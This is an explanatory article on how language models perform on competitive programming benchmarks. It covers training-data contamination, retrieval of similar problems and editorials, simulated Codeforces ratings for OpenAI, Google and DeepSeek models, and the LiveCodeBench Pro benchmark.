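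Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a duplicate in Olmo's data. This is compatible with the nearly equal averages in *CPRet*, because a small difference in average similarity can produce a large difference in the number of very close matches. The estimated shares with similarity above 0.80 suggest this.

### Which kind of similarity matters?

An older study, *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023), found that similarity to training data explained very little about model performance. It compared two large training collections with BIG-bench Lite and GLUE, which are sets of mostly language tasks, and measured similarity by word patterns, by embeddings and by how well a model predicted the text. None of these measures correlated significantly with scores on BIG-bench Lite, and they did not agree with one another. Within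 a task, the questions closest to a training document were no easier than the rest.

In one of their examples, a model can learn to tell whether a post comes from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. If the task is instead to tell whether the author wrote the post before or after noon, the model does no better than chance, even though the text is just as similar to the training data.

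Yauney and colleagues say they have not disproved that similarity matters. Their models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and small models that fail at most tasks can't show much effect from similarity. Scores did fall when they translated the same tasks out of English, which made the text less similar to the mostly English training data.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies define similarity differently. Yauney and colleagues measured general resemblance between texts, and the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues also suggests that such resemblance helps little by itself. Deng and colleagues trained their measure on problems with shared solutions, which are much more likely to help a solver. But in their data, pass rates rise across the whole similarity scale, including the low end, where true duplicates should be rare. Recall probably can't explain the rise at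 the low end, which might instead occur because standard problems tend to be easier. Researchers have also given models similar solved problems directly, which avoids some of this uncertainty.

### Do models recognize similar problems?

*AlgoSimBench* (Li and Mooney, 2025) tests the ability to notice that two problems are related, which might seem necessary for using an old solution. It uses contest problems that human experts had labeled by algorithm. Each of its 402 questions has a reference problem and four options. The correct option has the same algorithm labels as the reference problem but a very different story. The three wrong options have similar stories but need different algorithms.

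The best of 12 models, o3-mini, got 65.9% right, and the average was 45.1%. Embedding models that compared only the problem statements scored between 6.7% and 21.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the questions are designed to make similar wording misleading. A similarity score that relies on wording can therefore be badly wrong. The measure in *CPRet* should be more robust, since its training included duplicates with different wording, but Li and Mooney did not test it.

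Models did better when they first tried to solve each problem and then compared their attempts, and o3-mini reached 75.1% this way. The attempts did not have to be correct to help. The small model Qwen3-4B wrote working programs for only 16% of the problems, but comparing its programs still raised its score from 43.3% to 53.9%. Li and Mooney found no significant relationship between a problem's difficulty rating and how often models misjudged its similarity.

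These results suggest that a model can fail to match two problem statements but still use the same method when it starts to solve them. A model that scores poorly on *AlgoSimBench* may therefore still benefit from having seen similar problems.

Reusing an old method can also be a mistake. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) altered known contest problems so that the original solutions would fail. For example, a program that stores running totals can quickly answer many questions about sums over parts of a list. If the numbers change between questions, the program has to keep recomputing those totals and becomes too slow, so the altered problem needs a more complex method.

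Five older models solved 85.1% of the original problems on average, but only 53.6% of the altered ones. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 still dropped by 33.3% on a set of 52 problems. Some of the drop probably reflects greater difficulty, since many of the changes require more advanced algorithms. But Song and colleagues found that models reused the old solution or chose an algorithm that was too slow much more often than they made ordinary coding mistakes. In the recall model, a solver who always trusts a remembered solution would solve an altered problem only by remembering nothing and then solving it from scratch, with probability (1 − r)p. With r at 0.8, the stronger solver's chance would fall from 0.92 on a true duplicate to 0.12 on a misleading one.

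## Giving models solved problems and official explanations

Deng and colleagues could measure how closely a test problem resembled older ones, but not what a model remembered of them. Other researchers instead give a model the solution to a related problem, or the official explanation of the problem itself, and compare its results with and without that help. In experiments from 2024 to 2026, solutions to related problems usually helped a little. Official explanations helped much more, though most models still failed to write a working program for many of the problems.

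### Looking up similar problems

*Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, April 2024) tested models on 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a series of contests for school pupils. The problems date from 2011 to 2023 and are divided into bronze, silver, gold and platinum levels. On its own, GPT-4 solved 8.7% of all the problems. It solved 19.1% of those at bronze level and almost none at gold or platinum. The researchers estimated the human average at about 36%.

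They then let GPT-4 look up similar problems. It first wrote a draft solution, and a search program compared the words of the problem and the draft with the other 306 problems. Giving GPT-4 the two closest matches, with their explanations and code, raised its score to 14.3%. The score reached 20.2% when GPT-4 could also revise its program after seeing the results on the sample cases.

Shi and colleagues found that only 33% of the newly solved problems had a match with the same setting, which limits how many GPT-4 could have solved by finding near-copies. The olympiad sometimes reuses a setting, but even those pairs could need very different algorithms. For most of the others, GPT-4 had seen solutions to separate problems. In one case, its first program for finding a shortest path had several small bugs. The search found a different problem that uses the same standard algorithm, and GPT-4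 borrowed the structure of its solution.

The olympiad problems were public, so the similar solved problems might instead have reminded GPT-4 of solutions it had memorized. To check this, the researchers gave it similar problems without their solutions, and the benefit disappeared. They also found no significant overlap between GPT-4's programs and the published ones. Recall is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gain, although seeing a solution could still prompt a memory that the problem statement alone would not.

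Newer models solve far more of these problems than GPT-4 did. On Princeton University's *USACO* leaderboard, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, solved 69.7% of them with a system that looks up similar problems and textbook chapters. GPT-4 solved 12.5% with the same two kinds of lookup. The leaderboard has no result for GPT-5 without the lookups, and the problems had all been online since 2023 or earlier, so it's unclear how much the lookups or remembered solutions contributed to its score.

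### Matching by story or by method

A search that compares words can easily find the wrong problem. *Beyond the Surface* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a shop that lists its gifts in order of price. A buyer wants the most expensive gift within a budget. A program can find it by binary search, which checks the middle price, discards the half of the list that can't contain the answer, and repeats.

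Now suppose the buyer wants the set of gifts with the highest total price within the budget. If the prices are 3, 5 and 6 and the budget is 8, the best single gift costs 6, but the best set is the gifts at 3 and 5. Binary search doesn't find this set. The usual solution builds a table of the totals that combinations of gifts can make. The two shop problems have nearly the same wording, but a solution to one is little help with the other. A problem about choosing the strongest energy crystal a spaceship's reactor can safely take would be a better match for the single-gift problem, since binary search solves both.

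Zhang and colleagues built a search system called SolveRank to find matches of this kind. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote five versions of each training problem, each with a new story, and GPT-4o checked that the solution method had stayed the same. SolveRank learned to rank these rewrites above other problems, including some with similar wording. In a test on such rewrites, its top result was correct 68% of the time, compared with 13% for a search that matched words.

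In September 2025 they reported what percentage of 342 contest problems GPT-4o solved when given the retrieved problems and their code. This table converts the percentages into numbers of problems.

| Examples given to GPT-4o | Rated up to 1400 (222 problems) | Rated 1401 to 2000 (84 problems) | Rated above 2000 (36 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 31 | 5 |
| Random problems | 161 | 36 | 4 |
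| Matched by words | 166 | 38 | 4 |
| Matched by SolveRank | 171 | 37 | 6 |

Every kind of example lowered GPT-4o's score on easy problems. It could already solve most of them, and the extra text probably distracted it. Of the 120 medium and hard problems, it solved 36 without examples and 43 with SolveRank's examples.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that looking up related problems helps with harder ones, especially when the search matches by method. The evidence that matching by method helps more is thin. Random examples raised the total on those 120 problems to 40, word matching raised it to 42, and SolveRank raised it to 43. SolveRank's gain on the hardest group was also a single problem. GPT-3.5 solved four of the hardest problems with SolveRank's examples, up from two.

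An example matched by method can also mislead a model. SolveRank paired a problem about a tram that runs back and forth with one about a boat that drifts with the wind, because both ask for the earliest possible arrival. Given the boat problem as an example, GPT-3.5 compared only the initial directions of the tram and the passenger and ignored the tram's later returns.

A newer study from November 2026, *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, found a small benefit from similar examples and none from random ones. Six models each attempted 81 Codeforces problems under each condition. Of 486 attempts per condition, 87 succeeded without examples, 84 with random examples and 99 with similar ones. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, solved 50, 48 and 52 problems respectively. The search for similar examples compared only the wording of problem statements,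 so it probably missed useful problems that were worded differently.

Looking up a solution also adds little if the model already knows the method. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (October 2026), Maveli, Vergari and Cohen asked 13 fairly small models to write standard textbook algorithms. The models scored an average of 41.2% without help and 40.9% when given code for the algorithm from GitHub. On the 219 of 599 tasks that the models had failed most often, the code raised the score from 12.9% to 16.9%. Some of that rise may be chance, because the researchers picked those tasks for their low scores.

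The models in these three studies are all much weaker than the best current models, which would probably gain less from the same examples.

### Official editorials

A model that receives a problem's official editorial doesn't have to find a related problem or adapt its method. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, January 2026) tested 19 models with and without editorials on 83 problems from seven contests that the major contest sites do not host. Three were midterm exams for a competitive programming course at the National University of Singapore, and four were ICPC contests in Asia. The models were less likely to have seen these problems than ones from Codeforces, but they may have seen some of the ICPC material, which was in public repositories. The Singapore editorials had never been public.

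One of the Singapore problems concerns a row of seats divided into N pairs. Each student in the row studies either computing or arts. Students can move only into an empty neighboring seat, so they stay in the same order. The program must decide whether every computing student can end up in a pair with an arts student and, if so, print a seating plan.

The editorial's main solution takes the students in order and works out P(i), the smallest number of pairs of seats that the first i students need. Student i can share a pair with the student before, unless both study computing, or can sit alone if they study arts. This gives

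P(i) = 1 + min(P(i − 2), P(i − 1))

where the program skips any option that the rules forbid. A seating plan exists if P for the last student is at most N. A programmer who has read this still has to set the starting values, handle cases where neither option is allowed, and trace back through the choices to print the plan. The program must do all this within a second for up to 200,000 pairs of seats.

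GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both wrote incorrect editorials for this problem. DeepSeek-R1 assumed that students could move to any seat. GPT-5 went through the row from the left and paired neighbors who studied different subjects. A rule like this can fail even with four students. If the order is arts, arts, computing, arts, the students already fit into two pairs, but the rule pairs the second student with the third, which leaves the first and last on their own and requires three pairs. According to the official editorial, many human teams also rushed into a wrong solution of this type.

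The researchers tested each model without an editorial, with one it had written itself, and with the official one. Models had one attempt in C++ and could not run their code first. The last column of the table shows the score without an editorial divided by the score with the official one.

| Model | No editorial | Its own editorial | Official editorial | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% | 0.81 |
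| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% | 0.62 |

Writing an editorial first made no difference on average, although it helped DeepSeek-R1 considerably. A model's own editorial can only contain ideas the model could find, and a wrong editorial can commit the model to a bad plan. The official editorials raised the average score by 14.5 percentage points. *Coding Triangle* (July 2025) had already found that models' own editorials did not help significantly, while official ones helped much more but still left difficult problems unsolved.

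Hadhoud and colleagues also placed each model on the contest scoreboards as if it were a human team, counting only problems solved. On their scale, 0 is last place, 0.5 is the middle of the field and 1 is first place. Official editorials raised a model's average position by up to about 0.4. Editorials the model wrote itself raised it by up to about 0.2, though less consistently. Only a few models got above 0.8, mostly with the official editorials. The models ranked below strong human teams even with editorials, a large advantage the teams did not have.

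### Finding the idea and coding it

The experiment separates two abilities that an ordinary contest score combines. Suppose a model finds a workable method with probability q, and turns a workable method into a correct program with probability c. Without an editorial, its chance of success is

q × c

With an editorial that fully explains the method, the chance is c. Dividing the score without editorials by the score with them therefore gives a rough estimate of q, the ratio in the table. By this estimate, GPT-5 found a workable method for about 81% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4 for about 35%.

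For a more direct measure, an IOI medalist read the 22 editorials that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had written for the 11 problems in one of the Singapore exams, without knowing which model had written which. Fifteen described a correct method, and 12 of those led to an accepted program. The other three led to two programs that were too slow and one that crashed. None of the seven incorrect editorials led to an accepted program. At least on this exam, finding a correct method was a bigger obstacle for these two models than implementing it.

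GPT-5 failed 27 of the 83 problems without an editorial and 14 with the official one, so knowing the method removed about half of its failures. For the average model, about four-fifths of the failures remained. Hadhoud and colleagues attribute these to weak implementation, meaning trouble turning a method into correct and efficient code.

That is probably only part of the explanation. A model can be given an editorial and still not understand the method. Official editorials are usually short and written for readers who know the standard techniques. One left a faster solution as an exercise. DeepSeek-R1 solved two more problems with its own editorials than with the official ones. In a separate test, three open models did at least as well with editorials from stronger models as with their own, and sometimes better than with the official ones.

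Allowing only one attempt also made the models look worse at coding than they might be in a contest, where ICPC teams get the judge's verdict on their programs. When the researchers gave four open models these verdicts and let them revise their code up to five times, scores rose substantially. The researchers tried this only with editorials the models wrote themselves, but the same feedback would probably also fix some of the programs written from official editorials.

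Sometimes a model needs much less help than an editorial provides. In 2024, Shi and colleagues picked 15 olympiad problems that GPT-4 had never solved, 13 of them at bronze level. A human tutor who knew the solutions could tell the model that its algorithm was wrong, or work through a sample case, but could not name the right algorithm or correct the code. With this help GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15, while GPT-3.5 solved none. But some hints were quite specific, and for one problem the tutor asked whether the order of the cows could be used to calculate the number of steps directly.

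GPT-5 was the newest model in the editorial experiment. AI companies have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do now.

### What an archive leaves to the solver

An archive of old problems rarely contains a program that will pass a new problem's tests unchanged. More often it contains a method that the solver has to recognize as applicable, adapt to the new problem and turn into a program that runs within the limits. The solver must also notice when a method no longer works. Models often failed to do this on problems that Song and colleagues had altered.

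The simple model of recall in the previous section assumed that a solver remembers a working solution. If it remembers only the method, with probability r, its chance of success is

c × (q + (1 − q) × r)

On a hard problem where q is 0.2 and c is 0.3, a solver with no memory of the problem succeeds 6% of the time. If it is certain to remember a working program, it always succeeds, but if it is certain to remember only the method, it succeeds 30% of the time. In the editorial experiment, the average score on the hardest third of the problems rose only from 8.0% to 16.5%. This may help explain why models in the LiveCodeBench study solved few hard problems, even ones that closely resembled older problems.

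Knowing the method doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between strong and weak models. GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 60 percentage points without editorials and by 70 with the official ones. Editorials can also change which model does better, because the result then depends more on coding. Without editorials, o3 solved seven more problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with the official ones it solved seven fewer, partly because many of o3's answers did not compile or contained no program.

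## OpenAI's reasoning models and the Codeforces rating

In 2023 GPT-4 had a Codeforces rating of 392. In February 2025 OpenAI reported a rating of 2724 for o3, which would place it among the 200 best active contestants. The test used contests held after o3's training data ended, so the rise mostly reflects greater capability rather than memorized solutions. The exact figure is less certain, because it comes from a simulation and depends on how developers set it up.

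### From AlphaCode to o3

AlphaCode, an early system, wrote up to a million programs for a problem and submitted at most ten. Li and colleagues estimated its rating at 1238, higher than 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months, although its average finish was just below the middle of the field. They suggest that stronger contestants enter more contests, so the field in a typical round is stronger than users overall.

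AlphaCode 2, from 2023, also chose ten programs from up to a million. It solved nearly twice as many problems as its predecessor and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

The models in the OpenAI paper write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. The first, o1, could also write and run code while working on a problem. OpenAI then trained o1 further on programming problems and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing which programs to submit. It called the result o1-ioi, after the olympiad it was meant for. OpenAI trained the last model, o3, with much more reinforcement learning and gave it no hand-designed procedure for contests.

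| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which does not reason at length | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, without programs that failed the sample cases | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Better selection of solutions raised o1-ioi's Codeforces rating by 407 points without any change to the model, about as much as OpenAI gained by training o1-preview into o1.

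### How a model gets a human rating

OpenAI simulated 12 contests held from December 2023 to August 2024, all open to Codeforces' top division, with 102 problems in total. It left out one contest because a problem in it was inconvenient to grade.

For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs. OpenAI ranked them with a scoring function trained to predict which programs are good, then submitted up to ten. If any passed every test, the problem counted as solved. This is slightly more generous than the real contest, where contestants see the results of only some tests before the round ends.

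Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, and a model can work on every problem at once. To reduce this advantage, OpenAI looked up the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts and gave o3 their median score. The total of these scores in each contest determined where o3 would have finished. OpenAI then used the usual rating formula to find the rating that made o3's places in the 12 contests most likely, given the ratings of the human entrants. The same calculation recovered the known ratings of human contestants from their results.

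A rating of 2724 therefore means that o3's estimated scores would have put it about where a person with that rating finishes. The rating is a poor measure of speed. OpenAI expects that o3 would have earned a higher rating if its scores had been based on its real thinking time on a very large computer cluster.

The rating also belongs to the whole setup and not to o3 alone. From the paper's results for each problem, one can work out how many of the 102 problems o3 would have solved with less help:

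| Programs submitted per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | 46 on average |
| Ten, chosen at random | 62 on average |
| Ten, ranked highest out of 1,162 | 73 |

On one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, but the first one submitted passed. The best human contestants still solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, compared with 72% for o3.

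OpenAI took several precautions against contamination. During development, it tracked progress on a separate set of problems, mostly from the second division, and built the final test only once results on those were very strong. All the contests in the final test came after the cutoff for both stages of o3's training, and an embedding search found no sign that o3 had seen the problems. Such a search is better at finding copies than old problems that share a method, so o3 may still have known the main idea behind some of the test problems.

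### Two methods at the 2024 olympiad

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same limits as the human contestants, including 50 submissions per task.

The system treated each subtask as a separate problem and wrote 10,000 programs for it. The model also wrote code to generate random test inputs and check that they were valid. OpenAI ran the programs on 256 inputs and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. Programs that agree on every input are probably all right or all wrong, so there is little reason to submit more than one from the same group.

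A learned function scored each group, with deductions for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same group. OpenAI had tuned the deductions on past olympiads. The system worked through the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and each time submitted the best program from the best group.

The model scored 213 out of 600, close to the middle of the field. Choosing 50 programs at random would have earned 156 on average. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per task, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written programs good enough for gold, but the selection procedure didn't include enough of them in the 50 submissions.

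OpenAI later tested a newer version of o3 on the same six tasks. This time the model received each task whole and wrote 1,024 programs for it. OpenAI submitted the 50 programs per task that had taken the most computation to produce. They scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal under the normal submission limit. The olympiad took place after this version's training cutoff, and OpenAI also searched the training data for the tasks.

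During training, o3 learned to check its own work. It often wrote a slow, simple solution as well as a fast one and compared their answers on small random inputs. For "Backspace", this would mean trying every combination of typing and deleting on short strings and checking that the fast program gives the same answers.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* concludes that general reinforcement learning had made the hand-built procedure unnecessary. The scores support this, since o3 used a much simpler rule for choosing submissions and still did better than o1-ioi. But o3 also had far more training, so the scores don't show how much the self-checking contributed.

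### Hard for people, easy for o3

The paper lists how many of o3's 1,162 programs solved each problem. The results for the harder problems in contest 1984, a Codeforces round from June 2024, do not follow the human ratings. The last column of this table gives the rating a person would need, under the rating formula, to have the same chance of success.

| Problem | Human rating | Correct programs | Share correct | Implied solver rating |
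|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 1700 | 768 | 66% | 1820 |
| D | 2000 | 193 | 17% | 1720 |
| E | 2400 | 849 | 73% | 2570 |
| F | 2500 | 918 | 79% | 2730 |
| G | 3200 | 0 | 0% | below 1980 |
| H | 3300 | 138 | 12% | 2950 |

If human ratings measured difficulty for o3, the implied ratings in the last column would be roughly the same. A person who solves problem F 79% of the time should solve problem D more than 98% of the time, but only 17% of o3's programs solved D. The implied ratings are rough because a single program is not equivalent to a person's whole effort in a contest, but that can't explain why they differ by more than 1,200 points within one contest.

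Other contests show the same pattern. Only nine of o3's programs solved one problem rated 1700, while more than 1,000 solved each of two problems rated 2700. Two of the human ratings are probably wrong. Setters normally put the hardest problem last, but two contests end with problems rated 1900 and 2000, each straight after a problem rated 3500, and o3 never solved either final problem. Even without those two, the number of correct programs o3 wrote per problem ranges from 1 to 1,149 across the 21 problems rated 2000 to 2400.

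Large differences in human difficulty rating still predict how well o3 does. With ten ranked submissions, it solved 37 of the 38 problems rated below 2000, but only 3 of the 24 rated 3000 or higher. Between those ratings, much of the variation in its results comes from something other than the human rating. Some hard problems may use methods that were common in its training data, and some easier ones may need a kind of reasoning it was bad at. The paper's results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

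This makes any single rating less informative, because the formula describes a solver with one number. o3 would have looked much weaker if contest 1984 had included more problems like D, and stronger if it had included more like H. A person with the same overall rating would probably succeed and fail on different problems. Jha and Jha point out that technical reports on models typically give only an overall rating or pass rate, which hides the types of algorithm a model fails on.

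### How much a rating can move

A model that performs unevenly can get very different ratings from different contests. This happened with Nvidia's model in *Nemotron-Cascade*, so Nvidia averaged the model's results over 51 rounds.

Zheng and colleagues measured two other sources of variation. The first is the order of submissions. If a model writes several programs for a problem and one is correct, the penalty grows with each wrong program submitted before it. The order alone changed one model's rating in one contest by 394 points, although the average effect was much smaller.

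The second is chance. The same model's average rating varied by as much as 349 points across three runs on the same eight contests. In one top-division contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its estimated ratings for the two runs differed by 1,348 points. In a contest that hard, solving one problem can move a contestant past a large part of the field.

Developers don't always explain such choices. Zheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's first report on its R1 model gave a rating of 2029, while a later report gave 1530 for the same version.

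### The highest ratings of 2026

By 2026 several companies had reported ratings far above o3's. Google's February 2026 announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, gives 3455 for the reasoning system of that name. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 3206 for the larger of two new models, which would have ranked 23rd among human contestants. The highest figure is 3471, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports for a model released in September.

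These numbers come from different tests. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), Google used 222 problems from contests between April and October 2025, left out those rated 1500 or lower, and allowed one attempt at each. DeepSeek tested its V4 models on 114 problems from 14 top-division contests between May and November 2025. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and DeepSeek drew ten at random, in random order, as the submissions. It scored solved problems with OpenAI's method, computed the expected rating over all possible draws, and averaged the results across the 14 contests. Computing the expected rating removes the luck of submission order, but the result still depends on which contests DeepSeek chose.

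More thinking time also raises the rating. The larger V4 model was rated 2919 at its "high" reasoning setting and 3206 at its maximum. In the September report, a model with the same name is rated 3348. Its scores on other tests had also risen, so DeepSeek had probably updated the model, but the report describes the Codeforces test only as an internal benchmark.

Small rating differences between models therefore mean little. DeepSeek measured GPT-5.4 at 3168 and its own V4 model 38 points higher, and described the two as comparable. If a model's rating had a standard deviation of 300 points from contest to contest, its average over 14 contests would still have a standard error of about 80 points.

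### Near the top of the human scale

A rating is most precise where there are many people and problems of similar strength, and there are very few near 3471. Codeforces shows its ten highest-rated users beside its posts, and a May 2026 copy of the post *Deepseek Threat?* lists only five people above 3471. The leader, Benq, was rated 3792, and the tenth person was rated 3345.

These people's ratings also change. In an earlier copy of *Deepseek Threat?*, from January 2025, Benq's rating was 3468. Between then and May 2026, jiangly fell from 3898 to 3583 and tourist from 3840 to 3470. A model's estimated rating depends on these few people's ratings at the time of the contests and on how well they performed in them.

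Contest results contain almost no information about how far a solver is above the top humans. Suppose a model competes against five people, all rated 3500. If the model were also rated 3500, its average place would be 3.5. At 3900 it would be 1.45, and at 4300 it would be 1.05. The second increase of 400 points changes its average place by less than half a position. If the model wins every contest, each higher rating fits the results slightly better, so OpenAI's method would not produce a finite rating.

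OpenAI's test also has too few hard problems to distinguish well between very strong solvers. None of its 102 problems is rated above 3500. According to the formula, a solver rated 2800 would solve about 15 more of them than a solver rated 2400, but a solver rated 4300 would solve only about one more than a solver rated 3900.

Tests that count points have a more obvious ceiling. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard for olympiad problems, listed both Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 100% on November 19, 2026. Live finals compare models directly with the best people. In 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human in one such final, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

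### Does contest strength carry over to software work?

OpenAI also tested its reasoning models on two collections of practical tasks. HackerRank Astra has 65 small projects that involve several files and use common web frameworks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software, and the model must change the existing code to pass the tests. This table shows the gain from each model to the next, in rating points for Codeforces and percentage points for the other two.

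| From | To | Codeforces | HackerRank Astra | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1-preview | 450 | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| o1-preview | o1 | 415 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| o1 | o3 | 1,051 | not reported | 22.8 |

Contest ratings and practical scores rose together, and OpenAI concludes that better reasoning helps with both. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that contest skill itself carries over to practical work, because each new model differed from the last in several ways. For example, o3 was trained with much more computation than o1, and o1-preview wasn't trained to run code or edit files.

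A more direct test is to train a model on one kind of task and measure it on the other. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tested public models that other developers had trained further on fixing software issues. The extra training brought little or no improvement on 341 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. It also didn't consistently help with other kinds of tasks in Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

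The models were fairly small and had narrow extra training, and the study did not test whether practice on contest problems improves software work. It does show that a model can improve at one of these skills without improving at the other. Shibaev and colleagues accept that a large, consistent gap between two models on one benchmark is often a fair sign of a general difference. By that reasoning, the jump from o1 to o3 is evidence of a general improvement in programming, but a lead of 50 rating points isn't.

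The 2026 reports fit this reading. DeepSeek's larger V4 model had a slightly higher Codeforces rating than GPT-5.4 but completed fewer of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (67.9% versus 75.1%). *DeepSeek-V4* acknowledges that open models still trailed closed ones on coding-agent tasks.

DeepSeek's September model matched Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, scoring 74.2% against 74.0%. But despite a contest rating near the top of the human list, it trailed Opus 5 on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, 31.2% to 51.8%, and on ProgramBench, which requires a program to pass nearly all of its hidden tests, 20.3% to 37.0%.

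The September model was nevertheless much better at practical work than the V4 model it replaced. Its Codeforces rating was 182 points higher, and it scored 31.2% on the newer Terminal-Bench, compared with V4's 7.0%. After the initial training, DeepSeek had concentrated on building many practice tasks, a large share of them based on public code repositories and its employees' coding sessions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all the gains from this later stage to better data and practice environments. Much of the improvement in practical work therefore probably came from training on similar tasks.

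A contest problem states everything the program must do, so a Codeforces rating can't measure how well a model handles the vague requests that come up in a programmer's job. DeepSeek asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether the larger V4 model could be their main coding model. About half said yes and another 39% leaned that way, but they complained that it made trivial mistakes and misread vague requests.

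Contests only partly test efficiency. A program must finish within the time limit, but one that barely meets it gets the same verdict as one that runs ten times faster. *PerfArena* (2026) compared the speed, energy use and memory use of programs that models wrote for LeetCode contest problems. Twelve of the models solved more than 90% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7%. A model's share of correct programs was only weakly related to how fast its code ran.

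## LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of fresh problems judged by olympiad medallists

AI companies usually choose the contests behind their own Codeforces ratings, and a single rating doesn't show which problems a model failed. In June 2025, researchers including olympiad medalists released *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark meant to avoid both weaknesses. In the first tests, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems, and no model solved any of the hard ones. By September 2026, several open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored between about 70% and 84% on the whole benchmark. These overall scores include many easy problems, so comparing them with the earlier 53% overstates the improvement.

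### How the medalists built the test

The researchers collected 584 problems published before April 25, 2025, mainly from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI. They copied each problem during its contest, before solutions or editorials appeared online. They left out LeetCode, which had supplied many problems for the original LiveCodeBench, because its problems are easier and more likely to be in training data. Later models could still be trained on the collected problems.

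The benchmark has three tiers based on Codeforces ratings. Easy problems have ratings up to 2000, and a world-class contestant can typically solve one in about 15 minutes. Medium problems are rated up to 3000 and usually combine several known algorithms. Hard problems are rated above 3000, and more than 99.9% of participants can't solve them.

Codeforces lets anyone who has solved a problem edit its topic labels, and some users mislabel problems as a joke. Strong competitive programmers therefore relabeled every problem, and at least one other expert checked each label. The programmers also recorded whether each problem mainly requires knowledge, logic or observation.

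A knowledge-heavy problem becomes much easier for someone who knows the right technique. In an example from AtCoder, the program gets two strings of 0s and 1s and must find the fewest digits to change in the shorter one so that it appears inside the longer one. For 101 and 00010, the answer is 1, because changing the first digit gives 001. Counting the differences digit by digit at every position can take about 250 billion comparisons for strings of up to a million digits. The fast Fourier transform, a standard technique from signal processing, computes all the counts at once.

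A logic-heavy problem requires a long, careful derivation. One such problem asks how many ways there are to divide students into groups so that the gaps between the strongest and weakest member of each group add up to no more than a given limit. If the students have skills of 1, 3 and 4 and the limit is 1, there are two ways: everyone works alone, or 3 and 4 work together. The solution adds students in order of skill and keeps track of the total gap and the number of groups still open. No step is surprising, but a contestant has to get all of them right.

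Solving an observation-heavy problem depends on noticing a key fact. In one such problem, Alice and Bob start with a row of red and blue cells and take turns painting two neighboring cells white. Alice's pair must include a red cell and Bob's a blue one, and the first player who can't move loses. Whoever starts with more cells of their own color wins. If the counts are equal, only the lengths of the stretches where the colors alternate matter, and the results for those stretches eventually repeat every 34 cells. A contestant who notices this needs only about 20 lines of code.

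### The first results

The researchers gave each model one attempt per problem, with no web access and no way to run code. These are some of the 20 results.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high setting | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
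| GPT-4.1 | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 889 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

All the easy and medium percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 71, so o4-mini probably solved 38 of 71 medium problems. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for its solve rate runs from about 42% to 65%.

The models' zeros on the hard problems are what the Codeforces rating formula would predict. It gives a solver rated 2116 about a 0.1% chance of solving a problem rated 3300, so a person with that rating would almost certainly have scored zero too. Even someone rated 2400, the threshold for grandmaster, would solve only about one such problem in 180. The hard tier could separate the best few humans from everyone else, but not the 2025 models from one another.

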